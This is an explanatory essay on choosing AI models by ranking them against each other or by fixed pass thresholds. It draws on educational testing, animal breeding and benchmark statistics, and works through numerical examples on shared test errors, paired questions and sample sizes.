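# Choosing AI models by ranking them against each other or by fixed thresholds

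## Two ways of choosing among AI models

Organisations that want to use an AI model usually have several to choose from, and they usually test them first. They can rank the models by their results and choose the top one, or they can set a standard in advance and accept only the models that meet it. Both methods are older than AI, and schools and armies have long used them to select people.

A hospital might want a language model to draft discharge letters, the summaries that patients take to their family doctor. To choose among three models, it gives each the same 200 patient records and counts a letter as correct if it contains everything on a checklist. Before the test, the medical director sets a pass mark of 90% correct letters. Model A gets 84%, model B 81% and model C 76%. The hospital takes model A if it chooses by rank, but none of them if it applies the pass mark. If the scores had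 been 96%, 94% and 93%, model A would still have ranked first, but all three would have passed and the hospital could have taken the cheapest.

It is hard to tell which response to the original scores is right, because the same scores could arise in two situations. The checklist may have required a detail that many of the records did not contain, in which case all three models lost marks unfairly and model A is good enough to use. Or all three models may tend to leave out drug allergies, in which case model A is the best of three that nobody should use.

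In comparative evaluation, the selector judges a model by its position relative to the others in the candidate pool, which is the set of models under consideration. In absolute evaluation, the selector judges a model by whether its own score reaches a threshold, the minimum score for acceptance, which is fixed in advance. If another company enters a better model, model A can lose its place under comparative evaluation even though it hasn't changed, but its result under absolute evaluation stays the same.

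### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests

Educational testing has had names for this distinction since 1963, when the psychologist Robert Glaser published an article in *American Psychologist*. The testing specialist James Popham gives the background in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an ASCD article for teachers. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each score by comparing it with those of earlier trainees, the "norm group". This suited the air force well enough because it had limited places and wanted to fill them with the highest scorers.

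After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, a method of teaching in small steps with immediate feedback. Its designers kept revising their materials until nearly every student reached the goal. When almost everyone scores close to full marks, a student's rank carries hardly any information. Glaser therefore proposed interpreting a score by relating it to a described body of skill or knowledge. Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, an article on language testing, quote his definition, in which criterion-referenced measures "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", while norm-referenced measures "depend upon a relative standard".

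Popham illustrates the difference with a spelling test. A school spends the year teaching 250 difficult words, then tests students on a sample of them. On a criterion-referenced interpretation, a student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. On a norm-referenced interpretation, the same student might be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the norm group can spell.

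Glaser's original idea of a criterion did not include a pass mark. Fulcher and Svalberg trace the pass mark to a 1962 book by Robert Mager, and they regard the later habit of calling it the criterion as a corruption of the term. For them, the criterion is what a person must be able to do in the real setting, and the hard part is describing it. Someone who has to accept or refuse an AI model does need a cut-off, but Fulcher and Svalberg's complaint still applies, because a threshold of 90% means little until the selector can say what the percentage is of. The hospital's threshold, for example, is useful only if its checklist describes the required work well.

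Comparisons can also help set an absolute standard. In an example from Fulcher and Svalberg, designers of a test for trainee air traffic controllers may study strong, borderline and weak performers to find out what minimum competence looks like. The resulting standard is still absolute, provided it then stays the same no matter who takes the test.

### Four decisions a selector can face

How much the choice of method matters depends on what the selector has to decide. If a hospital's contract requires it to install exactly one of the three models next month, it only needs to rank them. A threshold may hinder the choice, since all three models could meet it, or none could.

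A selector may instead have to draw up a shortlist of fixed length. Suppose the hospital can afford to try two of twelve models on its wards. The number of places is settled before anyone sees a score, as it was for Glaser's bomber crews. The test only has to rank the right two models above the other ten, and the order within each group doesn't matter.

A company that wants to offer its staff a menu of approved models, by contrast, can admit every model that meets a fixed threshold, whether that is zero or twelve. Each model's result doesn't depend on how the others did. A ranking has no natural cutoff, because the gap between the seventh and eighth models looks much like any other gap unless some outside standard falls between them.

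Finally, the selector may have to decide whether to deploy a model at all or have doctors continue writing the letters. A ranking of the three models cannot settle this, because one would come first even if all three were unfit for the work. The hospital has to know how good model A is, or at least whether it is better than the doctors, which would require the doctors to take the test as well.

Real selections often combine several of these decisions. A public body might first decide whether any model is safe enough to deploy and then choose the best one to buy, and it may use a single table of results for both.

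### One test, two decision rules

Popham argues in his ASCD article that a single table can serve both purposes. Strictly speaking, he says, only interpretations of a score are norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, not the tests themselves. He describes a school district that builds a test to check whether students have mastered three mathematical skills. After some years the district has enough results to draw up tables of how students compare, so it can read every score in both ways without changing the questions.

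Choosing the AI model with the highest score on a shared test is a form of ranking, though people easily overlook this. A hospital that picks model A because it scored 84% and another model scored 81% has used only the order of the scores, even though 84% looks like an absolute measurement. Adding ten points to every candidate's score shows which method a selector is really using. The method is comparative if the change cannot affect the decision, and relies on some fixed standard if it can. A pass mark is also comparative if the selector sets it after seeing the results so that a third of the candidates will pass, because it would rise by ten points along with the scores.

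The two rules require different things of a test, so a test can be good enough for one but not the other. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, their study of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In their account, reliability depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, and an evaluation that ranks systems reliably may still give unreliable absolute scores.

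### Benchmarks, leaderboards, harnesses and judges

A benchmark is a test for AI models with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to psychological and educational tests, with models as the test takers. They list four components of a classic benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a performance measure, and a public leaderboard. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a shared test or by users' votes. Comparing models is therefore part of a classic benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace this design to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress.

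Glaser's difficulty with uniformly successful students also arises with AI models. MNIST is an early benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise handwritten digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods get about 99.87% of them right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. It is now nearly useless for telling good models apart, but the absolute result, that a model reads these digits almost without error, is as informative as it ever was.

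Both methods use a table of results that Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook. Each row is a system under test, each column is a question or task, and each cell records how that system did on that task. Their table for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering, has 134 rows and 500 columns. To rank systems, the selector compares the average of one row with the averages of the others, whereas to apply a threshold, the selector compares a row's average with a number fixed beforehand.

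A harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs a model. On agent benchmarks, Truong and Koyejo treat each combination of model and harness as one test taker, and so as one row, because the harness contributes substantially to the result. A hospital buying a finished product gets both and can judge them together, but one that plans to build its own software around the model has reason to ask how much of a published score is due to the model.

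Many tasks, such as writing discharge letters, have no answer that a computer can look up. For these, testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studies both methods. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one output at a time, for instance from 0 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs. Pointwise scores can be used either to rank models or to set a threshold, while pairwise verdicts are already comparisons.

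### The four parts of a score

A small model of what goes into a score shows exactly where ranking and thresholds part ways:

**score = g + d + c + e**

A school class sitting a mathematics exam illustrates the four terms. The shared quality, g, is the set of strengths and weaknesses all the pupils have in common, perhaps because their teacher explained algebra well but never taught fractions. The individual quality, d, is how one pupil's ability differs from the rest, perhaps through more practice at home. The common shock, c, is an error in the exam that changes everyone's score by the same amount, such as a misprint that lowers each score by five marks. The individual noise, e, is error that differs from pupil to pupil, such as the effect of a lucky guess or a headache.

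The sum g + d is true quality, which the selector cares about, and c + e is error. For AI models, a lenient judge or a faulty answer key can produce a common shock. Individual noise has many sources. Truong and Koyejo include the randomness in how a language model usually generates its answers, which can make it succeed on one run and fail on the next.

A ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting model B's score from model A's cancels both g and c, because each is the same for both models. The ranking therefore usefully removes the common shock, but it also removes the shared quality, which may be a drawback. A threshold keeps both, so it responds to a failing that all the candidates share and responds in the same way to an error in the test.

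Two explanations fit the hospital's scores. In the table, g is the average true quality of the three models, so the values of d add up to zero.

| Situation | Model | g | d | c | e | Score | True quality (g + d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty checklist | A | 92 | +3 | −12 | +1 | 84 | 95 |
| | B | 92 | +2 | −12 | −1 | 81 | 94 |
| | C | 92 | −5 | −12 | +1 | 76 | 87 |
| Shared failing | A | 80 | +3 | 0 | +1 | 84 | 83 |
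| | B | 80 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 81 | 82 |
| | C | 80 | −5 | 0 | +1 | 76 | 75 |

In both situations, the ranking correctly puts model A first. The threshold of 90 wrongly rejects two models when the checklist is faulty. When the models share a failing, it rightly rejects all three, while a hospital that chooses by rank installs a model seven points below its own standard. Which rule does better over many such choices depends largely on how much g and c vary.

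Researchers who study measurement use more detailed versions of this sum. Truong and Koyejo present one of these, generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972. It splits a score into an overall average, the effects of the model, the question and the rater, the interactions among these, and a remainder. In the terms used above, the effect of the model is d. The effect of a hard question or a harsh rater belongs to c. The effect of a question that happens to suit one model, or of a rater who dislikes one model's style, belongs to e, as does the remainder. The overall average includes both the shared quality g and any fault common to all the questions and raters, and adding more questions of the same kind will not separate the two.

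Hardy and colleagues point out that an effect cancels out of a comparison only when the candidates face the same conditions. If model A runs in one harness and model B in another, the difference between the harnesses becomes part of the difference between their scores. Simply adding up the effects is also a simplification, because a misprinted question doesn't lower the score of a pupil who would have got it wrong anyway, and a model near 100% has little room to gain from a lenient judge. Hardy and colleagues add up their effects on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which works better for models that solve nearly everything or nearly nothing.

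The hospital cannot tell from any of this which half of the table it is in, because the three scores are the same in both. A doctor could probably find out in an afternoon by reading a few dozen of the failed letters.

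## How shared errors and shared quality decide which method wins

A hospital making a single decision can read the failed letters, but a purchasing agency that tests ten new models every few months needs a rule that works well on average across many pools and versions of the test. The agency can work out a rule's average performance from the sum of g, d, c and e, once it has a typical size for each term.

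Suppose that the four terms vary independently and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. Zero stands for the quality of an average candidate over the years. Individual quality d has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its values lie within one unit of zero, and individual noise e has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each model's d is drawn separately, whereas the values in the hospital's table were constructed to add up to zero. Ten models can therefore all be weak by chance, even if they share nothing.

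The agency can take the top scorer in every round or admit every model that reaches a threshold. To make the comparison fair, it sets the threshold so that 10% of all models pass in the long run. Both rules then select one model per round on average, although three models may pass the threshold in one round and none in the next.

### Ten candidates that share nothing

When g and c are both zero, a score contains only d and e. Their variances add up to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the score's standard deviation is √1.25, or 1.12. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.72. Part of that is luck, so a winner's score usually overstates its quality. Real quality accounts for 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the variance, and the winner's true quality averages 80% of 1.72, or 1.38.

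The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the agency must set its threshold at 1.43. Models above that line score 1.96 on average, and 80% of 1.96 is 1.57. The threshold therefore selects better models than the ranking does.

Animal breeders have long used this calculation. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selective breeding, gives the general form:

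**average true quality of those selected = variance of true quality × selection intensity ÷ standard deviation of scores**

Selection intensity is how far the average selected candidate scores above the average candidate, measured in standard deviations of the score. The chapter gives 2.06 when the best 5% of animals breed and 1.27 when the best 25% do. The intensity is 1.755 when the best 10% overall are selected, but 1.54 when the best candidate is selected from each separate group of ten.

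The difference between 1.755 and 1.54 arises because the threshold can reject a whole pool of weak models, while the ranking takes one model from every pool. Each model has a 90% chance of failing the threshold, so all ten fail in about 35% of rounds (0.9^10). The threshold selects no models in those rounds and compensates by selecting more than one in stronger rounds.

### Adding a common shock or shared quality

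If the test also varies in difficulty from round to round, so that the common shock c has a standard deviation of 1, the ranking is unaffected. But the variance of the scores rises to 2.25, and the agency has to raise its threshold to 1.92 to keep admitting 10%. Many of the models that pass now do so because they took an easy version of the test. The passing models score 2.63 on average, but their true quality averages only 1.17, which is 1 ÷ 2.25, or 44%, of that score.

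If the shared variation is real quality instead, with g at a standard deviation of 1 and c at zero, the agency sees the same pattern of scores and sets the same threshold. Now 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%, of a passing score reflects true quality, and the admitted models have an average true quality of 2.34. The ranking still gives 1.38, because it takes one model from every round, so good and bad rounds average out.

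| What the ten candidates share | Threshold | Rounds in which nobody passes | Mean true quality, ranking | Mean true quality, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.43 | 35% | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| A common shock (standard deviation 1) | 1.92 | 57% | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| Shared quality (standard deviation 1) | 1.92 | 57% | 1.38 | 2.34 |

With either kind of shared variation, the threshold admits no models in more than half of the rounds and an average of 2.3 in the others. This clustering is sensible if the rounds with admissions had better models, but not if they had easier tests.

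The agency could also fail to notice that its test varies, and leave the threshold at 1.43. About 17% of models would then pass, and their average quality would drop to 0.99.

In this example, ranking does better than a fixed threshold once the standard deviation of the common shock exceeds about 0.61. More generally, for a pool of ten with no shared quality, ranking wins once the standard deviation of the shock exceeds about 55% of the standard deviation of scores within a pool. Any table of results shows roughly how far the scores within a pool spread, but it doesn't show the size of the shock.

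The crossing point also depends on the number of candidates. With the same d and e, and a threshold that again admits one model per round on average, it is 0.91 for pools of three and 0.40 for pools of a hundred. The best of a hundred models is rarely poor, so being able to reject the whole pool helps less, and a smaller error in the test cancels the benefit.

Shared quality, g, makes the threshold much more robust to the common shock, c. If g has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of c has to reach 2.06 before ranking does as well as the threshold. If both are 1, the threshold gives 1.95 and ranking gives 1.38. So a selector who knows only that the test is erratic can't conclude that ranking is better, because the quality of the pools may vary just as much.

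Hardy and colleagues show that a score is harder to reproduce than a rank, but their result does not show whether ranking or a threshold selects better models. They use two reliability coefficients, one for rankings and one for absolute scores. In the simple model, the coefficient for rankings is var(d) ÷ (var(d) + var(e)), where "var" stands for variance. The coefficient for absolute scores also has var(c) in its denominator, so it can never be higher. But both coefficients describe how well a test separates the models of one population, and they treat the general level of that population as a constant. They therefore leave out shared quality, the source of a threshold's main advantage.

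### Weighing the pool against the candidate

Both rules waste information. Ranking ignores how well the pool did as a whole, and a threshold treats a point that the whole pool gained like a point by which one model leads the others. Under the same assumptions, the best estimate of a candidate's true quality gives the two separate weights:

**estimated quality = B × (pool mean score) + W × (own score − pool mean score)**

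With n candidates in the pool, the weights are:

**W = var(d) ÷ (var(d) + var(e))**

**B = (var(g) + var(d)/n) ÷ (var(g) + var(c) + (var(d) + var(e))/n)**

Each weight is the share of variance that comes from real quality in the quantity it multiplies. A model's lead over its pool contains only d and e, since g and c cancel. The pool mean contains g and c in full, plus the averages of ten values of d and ten of e, each with a tenth of the variance of a single value. Because the terms are normal and independent, the lead and the pool mean are also independent, so the two estimates can be added.

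Pure ranking leaves out the B term. This doesn't change the order within a single pool, because the term is the same for every candidate, but it matters when the selector compares candidates from different rounds or decides whether any of them is good enough. Scoring on a fixed scale is equivalent to setting B equal to W, because the pool mean then cancels, leaving only the model's own score. This is exactly right when g makes up the same fraction of the shared variation as d does of the individual variation. It is also right when nothing is shared, as in the first example, where both weights are 0.8.

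B depends heavily on whether the pools or the test varies more. Suppose n is 10 and d and e both have a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes W 0.5. If g has a standard deviation of 1 and c has one of 0.25, B is 1.025 ÷ 1.1125, or about 0.92. Swapping those two values, so that the test varies more than the pools do, lowers B to 0.0875 ÷ 1.1125, or about 0.08.

Suppose the agency compares two models from different rounds. Model X scored 1.0 in a round that averaged 1.0, and Model Y scored 0.5 in a round that averaged −0.5. If the shared variation comes mostly from quality, the estimated quality is 0.92 for X and 0.04 for Y, so X is far better. If it comes mostly from errors in the test, the estimates are 0.08 for X and 0.46 for Y, so the agency should prefer Y despite its lower score.

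This is an old formula in breeding, where a family of siblings takes the place of the pool. Breeders have to decide how much weight to give an animal's own performance and how much to give its family's average, and the standard reference is a 1947 paper by the American geneticist Jay Lush. The index in Wei and Lindgren's *Gain and Effective Population Size Following Index Selection with Variable Weights* gives the family mean a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remainder to the individual's deviation from that mean. A weight of 0 uses only the deviations, as a ranking does. A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to using the individual's own score, as a fixed scale does, and a weight of 1 uses only the family mean. The weight with the highest expected gain depends on the variances. It would be about 0.65 and about 0.14 for the two cases above, so a fixed scale gives the pool too little weight in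 the first case and far too much in the second.

Wei and Lindgren are willing to give up some gain to avoid inbreeding, which results when a heavy weight on families fills the next generation with relatives. An agency that wants a varied set of models has a similar reason to dislike a rule that admits related models together.

Plant breeding offers some evidence of the combined estimate's value. *Phenotypic Selection in Ornamental Breeding* (Molenaar, Boehm and Piepho, 2018) compared selection on individual performance with selection on an index that adds family information. In carnations, the index was at least as efficient for every trait, and clearly better for flower size in standard carnations and vase life in miniature ones. In *Pelargonium zonale*, a common balcony geranium, it was better for traits with low heritability, meaning that little of the variation was genetic. This fits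 the formula, because a noisy individual result has a small W, so the family average supplies more of the breeder's information. However, Molenaar and colleagues judged efficiency by simulating from their fitted statistical models, so the comparison partly assumes that those models are right.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula needs the variances of all four terms, which selectors barely know in practice. Even the variance of quality among candidates is hard to estimate, because each candidate provides only one value of d. Anand had 42 systems, an unusually large number, on each of three public sets of questions, with 350,000 judgments in all. He could estimate the smallest detectable difference between two systems to within about 7%, but the uncertainty interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. That variance also depends on which systems are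 included. In Anand's pairwise comparisons, differences between systems made up 36% of all variation, and removing the 2023 models cut this to less than 20%.

The coefficient that Hardy and colleagues calculate for ranking models has the same form as W. It ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 across their benchmarks, but they estimate it on the log-odds scale, so it is only a rough guide to W for percentages. If d has a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of ten candidates would have an average true quality of 0.59 at the bottom of that range and 1.41 at the top. A selector who uses a value from another benchmark could badly misjudge how much a lead of a few points means.

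The uncertainty may be greater for safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to four safety benchmarks, using five models and four harnesses. Three checks on the result, which varied the data or the method, gave reliability estimates of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00. All three intervals began at zero and ended between 0.75 and 0.89. Five or six models are too few to tell whether the differences in safety scores mean almost nothing or a great deal.

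The size of the common shock is no easier to find. Part of it comes from the harness, if the selector uses a different harness from the one the threshold was chosen for. Hardy and colleagues list several estimates of this effect for GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. Under one standard method, the harness accounts for 4% of the total variation in results and the model for 3%. Under a Bayesian version of the same method, the figures are 47% and 2%. The data cover only two harnesses, too few to settle the size of the effect. The harness matters more than the choice of model on either estimate, but the agency would still not know what value of var(c) to put into the formula.

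Assuming normality makes expected true quality rise in a straight line with the score, so a model with a higher score is always the better bet. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that this relationship can fail when the underlying values are skewed, and that selection itself tends to push them away from normality. Among the ten candidates that share nothing, suppose that one model in twenty had the test questions in its training data, which adds three units to its score. A model that scores 2.0 probably had not seen the questions, and its expected true quality is 1.24. A model that scores 3.5 has an 86% chance of having seen them, and its expected true quality is only 0.72, so the agency would do better to choose the model with the lower score. Both rules wrongly favor the higher score, and neither B nor W can correct this, though a check for leaked questions might.

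The formula also ignores how the pool was assembled, so if anyone can enter models, a developer can manipulate the pool mean. In the earlier case where errors in the test dominate, a model that scores 1.0 in a pool averaging zero has an estimated quality of 0.5. If its developer enters ten poor models that score −2 each, the pool average falls to −1 and the estimate rises to 0.93, because the formula treats the low average as evidence of a hard test. The poor models affect any rule that measures a candidate by its distance from the average, but they don't affect which model ranks first or a fixed threshold.

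Finally, the comparison in the table assumes that leaving a round empty does no harm. A threshold's average is high partly because it selects no candidate in some rounds, which a selector who must fill one place per round can't do. Suppose the agency can use only one model from each round, the candidates have no shared errors or shared quality, and an empty place is worth zero, the same as an average candidate. Taking the best model that passes then yields 1.08 per round, compared with 1.38 for always taking the top model. In rounds where no candidate passes, the best one still has an average quality of 0.84. The threshold is therefore better only if the agency's fallback, such as the model it already uses, is worth more than 0.84. The hospital's fallback is its doctors, so a sensible threshold there depends on how well they write the letters.

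### Telling a hard test from a weak pool

B is therefore the difficult quantity to estimate. One round of scores can't show how much of the pool mean comes from g and how much from c. An average of −1 fits a pool of ordinary quality and a test that is one unit too hard just as well as it fits a weak pool and a fair test, or any other combination with the same sum. Testing more models makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate its two parts. Many rounds help a little more because they show how much the sum varies over time, but not whether the pools or the tests caused the variation. A question that every model gets wrong is ambiguous in the same way, because the answer key may be wrong or the models may all lack the same skill.

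Cattle breeders face this problem whenever they compare animals on different farms. A herd that grows fast may have good genes or good pasture. Tarrés, Fina and Piedrafita (2010), in *Connectedness among herds of beef cattle bred under natural service*, explain that breeders usually separate the two with reference sires, bulls whose calves grow up in several herds. If one bull's calves do much better on one farm than on another, the farm is probably the reason. Without such links, breeders can still calculate an answer, but they have to assume that the herds started out genetically alike. If the herds didn't, the calculation underestimates the real differences between animals on different farms, which means that the value of B in the formula is too low.

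Tarrés and colleagues measured how strong these links were in the Bruna dels Pirineus, a Catalan breed in which farmers rarely use artificial insemination and few bulls have calves in more than one herd. They simulated the animals' growth using the real family trees and 76 herds, then checked how accurately the standard method recovered the true differences between herds. For a moderately heritable trait, only 17% of the comparisons between herds were accurate enough by their standard when the method used only links through bulls. Including all known relatives, such as mothers, raised this to 71%. Useful links can therefore exist without planning, but they depend on good records.

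Other breeding studies support the point. *Comparison of Models Fitting Alternative Contemporary Group Definition and Data Editing Procedures* found that more than 90% of groups of Nellore cattle were connected for most traits. Almost half of those animals came from artificial insemination, which spreads the calves of proven bulls over many farms. In *Combined purebred and crossbred genetic evaluation of Columbia, Suffolk, and crossbred lamb*, the links between the two pure breeds were weak, and the researchers set the genetic covariance between them to zero. That assumption may well be reasonable, but it takes the place of missing evidence.

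The AI equivalent of a reference sire is a reference model, an existing model that takes the test in every round. If it scored 0 last time and −1 this time, and nobody has changed it, the new test is probably about one unit harder. The correction is imperfect because the reference model's scores contain noise. With e at 0.5, the difference between two of its scores has a standard deviation of 0.71. The resulting error is the same for every candidate in the round, so it acts as a new common shock. Because 0.71 is above the crossing point of 0.61 from the first example, ranking still does better. Using two reference models reduces the standard deviation to 0.50, so the threshold does better again, and using four reduces it to 0.35.

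A reference model has to stay the same, but the company that hosts it may update it without changing its name. A harder test may also lower the reference model's score by more or less than it lowers the candidates' scores, which makes the correction wrong by the difference. Using several reference models of different strengths at least makes such a problem visible.

The agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied already have links of this kind, since nine of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks. The researchers use this overlap to partly separate the effects of models, harnesses and benchmarks. They warn that Bayesian assumptions can produce numbers for groups of results that share no models, but can't replace the missing link. The warning also applies to B, because anyone can choose plausible values for var(g) and var(c) and get an estimate to two decimal places.

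Reference models only make one test comparable with another. If last year's checklist had the same fault as this year's, the two will agree and both will be wrong. To find the fault, the selector needs material whose quality is known from another source. The hospital could ask senior doctors to write fifty letters, have colleagues confirm that they are correct, and mark them with the same checklist as the models' letters. About six of the fifty would fail under the faulty checklist in the example, but hardly any should fail under a sound one. A checklist that wrongly fails 12% of good letters would pass all fifty only about once in 600 tries, so if all fifty passed, that would point strongly to a failing that the three models share, such as the missing drug allergies. It would not prove it, because the checklist might still wrongly fail good letters written in a model's style.

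Fifty letters are enough to distinguish a 12-point fault from no fault, but not to measure it precisely. If six fail, the true error could easily be between about 3 and 21 points. Adding 3 points to model A's 84% score would leave it below the 90% pass mark, while adding 12 would put it well above. With 200 letters and the same failure rate, the range narrows to about 7 to 17 points, and the hospital could accept model A with reasonable confidence.

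## Comparing models on the same questions and with the same judge

The hospital tested its three models on the same 200 patient records, which statisticians call a paired test. This is better than giving each model its own 200 records, because if the records happen to include many complicated cases, all three scores fall together and the gaps between them change much less. Sharing records helps more when the models tend to fail on the same ones.

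### How shared questions reduce noise

Suppose a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The marks of a model with accuracy p then have a variance of p × (1 − p). When models A and B answer the same n questions, the gap between their average scores has this variance:

**variance of the gap = (var A + var B − 2 × correlation × sd A × sd B) ÷ n**

Here "sd" is the standard deviation, and the correlation measures how much the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If they answer separate questions, the correlation is zero and the last term disappears.

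If two models have accuracies of 0.70 and 0.72 and a correlation of 0.5, their variances are 0.21 and 0.2016, which add up to 0.4116. Subtracting the correlation term halves that sum. The tester then needs about 1,980 shared questions for the two-point gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual limit for 95% confidence. With separate questions, each model would have to answer about 3,950.

The correlation of 0.5 means both models are right on about 61% of the questions and both are wrong on 19%. The gap between their scores depends entirely on the remaining 21%, where one model is right and the other wrong. Two uncorrelated models with the same accuracies would disagree on 41% of the questions, so their gap would vary more by chance.

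Even with 1,980 questions, a tester will miss a true two-point gap about half the time, because the measured gap will often fall short of two points. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 4,040 shared questions, or 8,080 separate ones per model.

By this standard, the hospital cannot be sure that model A is better than model B. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the three-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to +8. The hospital would need about 620 records for a gap of that size to reach 1.96 standard errors. Model A's eight-point lead over model C is already clear with 200 records.

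In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) urged developers to report paired differences at a time when most published only the scores. His example uses invented results for two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three benchmarks, but the only difference the results establish is Galleon's lead on the third. That lead is 2.5 points in mathematics, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points in coding and 2.7 in multilingual arithmetic, but both intervals include zero.

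The formula assumes that each question is drawn independently. But many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test built this way. The hospital would have the same problem if its 200 records came from only 40 patients.

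Miller also suggests that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. His example assumes a three-point gap between two models, an 80% chance of detecting it, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, and no randomness in their answers. Under those assumptions, pairing halves the variance, but he reduces it by only a third. Correcting this error lowers the figure to about 730 questions. Right-or-wrong scores vary more, however, so comparing two models with accuracies near 70% would take about 1,800.

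### When a comparison is less noisy than a threshold

A threshold is a known number that adds no noise, so the gap between model A's score and a threshold has a variance of var A ÷ n, where n is the number of questions. If models A and B have equal variances, the gap between their scores has a variance of 2 × (1 − correlation) × var A ÷ n. This is smaller than the variance of the gap to a threshold only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

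This condition fits the earlier division of a score into four parts. A hard batch of questions lowers every model's score, so it is a small common shock, c. Luck that affects only one model is individual noise, e. Comparing a model with a threshold includes one c and one e, while comparing two models cancels c but includes two values of e. Comparing two models is therefore less noisy when c varies more than e, which is equivalent to a correlation above 0.5 between their scores.

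When the variances of two models' scores differ, a tester can measure model A's lead over model B more precisely than A's distance from a fixed threshold only if the correlation between their scores exceeds sd B ÷ (2 × sd A). Some pairs of models cannot meet this condition. If A has 95% accuracy and B has 80%, the correlation would have to exceed 0.92, but two sets of right-or-wrong marks with those averages cannot correlate by more than 0.46.

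Randomness in the answers also keeps correlations low. Miller gives the example of a benchmark whose questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always gets right. Differences in difficulty account for a third of the variance in single answers, and chance accounts for the rest. Two models with exactly the same probability of success on every question would therefore have a correlation of only 0.33. Averaging two answers per question from each model raises the correlation to 0.5, and averaging four raises it to 0.67. Repeated answers make both methods more precise, but they help the comparison more.

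These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a much larger set, but some thresholds apply to a fixed list, as when a regulator requires a model to refuse 95 of 100 specified requests. The difficulty of the list is then part of the standard, and the only error comes from randomness in the models' answers. Because that randomness is independent between models, comparing two models has about twice the variance of testing one against a threshold.

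The 0.5 condition also applies only to noise that shrinks as the test gets longer. The hospital's faulty checklist would take 12 points off every model's score whether the test used 200 records or 20,000. Model A is six points below the pass mark, with a standard error of 2.6. The hospital therefore has stronger statistical evidence that A fails its checklist than that A beats B, but it still doesn't know whether the checklist is right.

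### Choosing what to mark

A tester who wants only the gap between two systems can also mark fewer answers. In *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016) studied this for search engines, where people judge whether each result is relevant to the query. Because judging every result costs too much, the researchers judge a random sample and give more weight to results that were less likely to be selected. The estimates have no systematic error as long as every result that contributes to the score could have been selected.

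Researchers have derived separate sampling plans for comparing two systems, comparing several systems with a baseline, and ranking several systems. In their experiments, these plans generally needed at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling methods.

Such savings come from not having to judge results that both systems share. Suppose two search engines each return ten results for a query, and eight of these are the same documents in the same positions. The eight add equal amounts to both scores, so the tester can find the gap by judging only the results in the other two positions. To find out whether either engine reaches a threshold, the tester has to judge some of the eight as well. If the plan gives those eight no chance of selection, the tester can't calculate an unbiased absolute score afterwards, so a tester who may later want one should decide that before judging begins.

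### Finding the best model and finding every good one

The choice between ranking and a threshold also affects how many questions each model should answer. For five models with known accuracies, the table shows the number of questions at which each gap equals 1.96 standard errors. The comparisons with the leader use shared questions and a correlation of 0.5.

| Model | True accuracy | Questions to separate it from the leader | Questions to separate it from a threshold of 60% |
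|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | – | 15 |
| Q | 78% | 1,590 | 20 |
| R | 70% | 72 | 81 |
| S | 61% | 22 | 9,140 |
| T | 50% | 9 | 96 |

The smallest of these numbers are rough, because the normal approximation works poorly for short tests, but the two columns still differ greatly. A tester looking for the best model should devote nearly all the testing to P and Q, whereas a tester looking for every model above 60% can accept those two almost immediately and should devote nearly all the testing to S.

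Testing a single model very close to the threshold can use up the whole budget, and so can separating two models nearly tied for first place. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. If the agency doesn't mind whether it admits a model within two points of the threshold, it can stop testing S much earlier.

Statisticians have studied problems of this kind since the 1950s under the name "ranking and selection". Computer scientists picture a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play next. They call finding the best machine "best-arm identification" and finding every machine above a given payout the "thresholding bandit problem". In both cases the gambler doesn't know the payouts, so the plan has to adapt as results come in. Checking the results repeatedly makes a false winner more likely, so such plans need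 stricter stopping limits than a test of fixed length.

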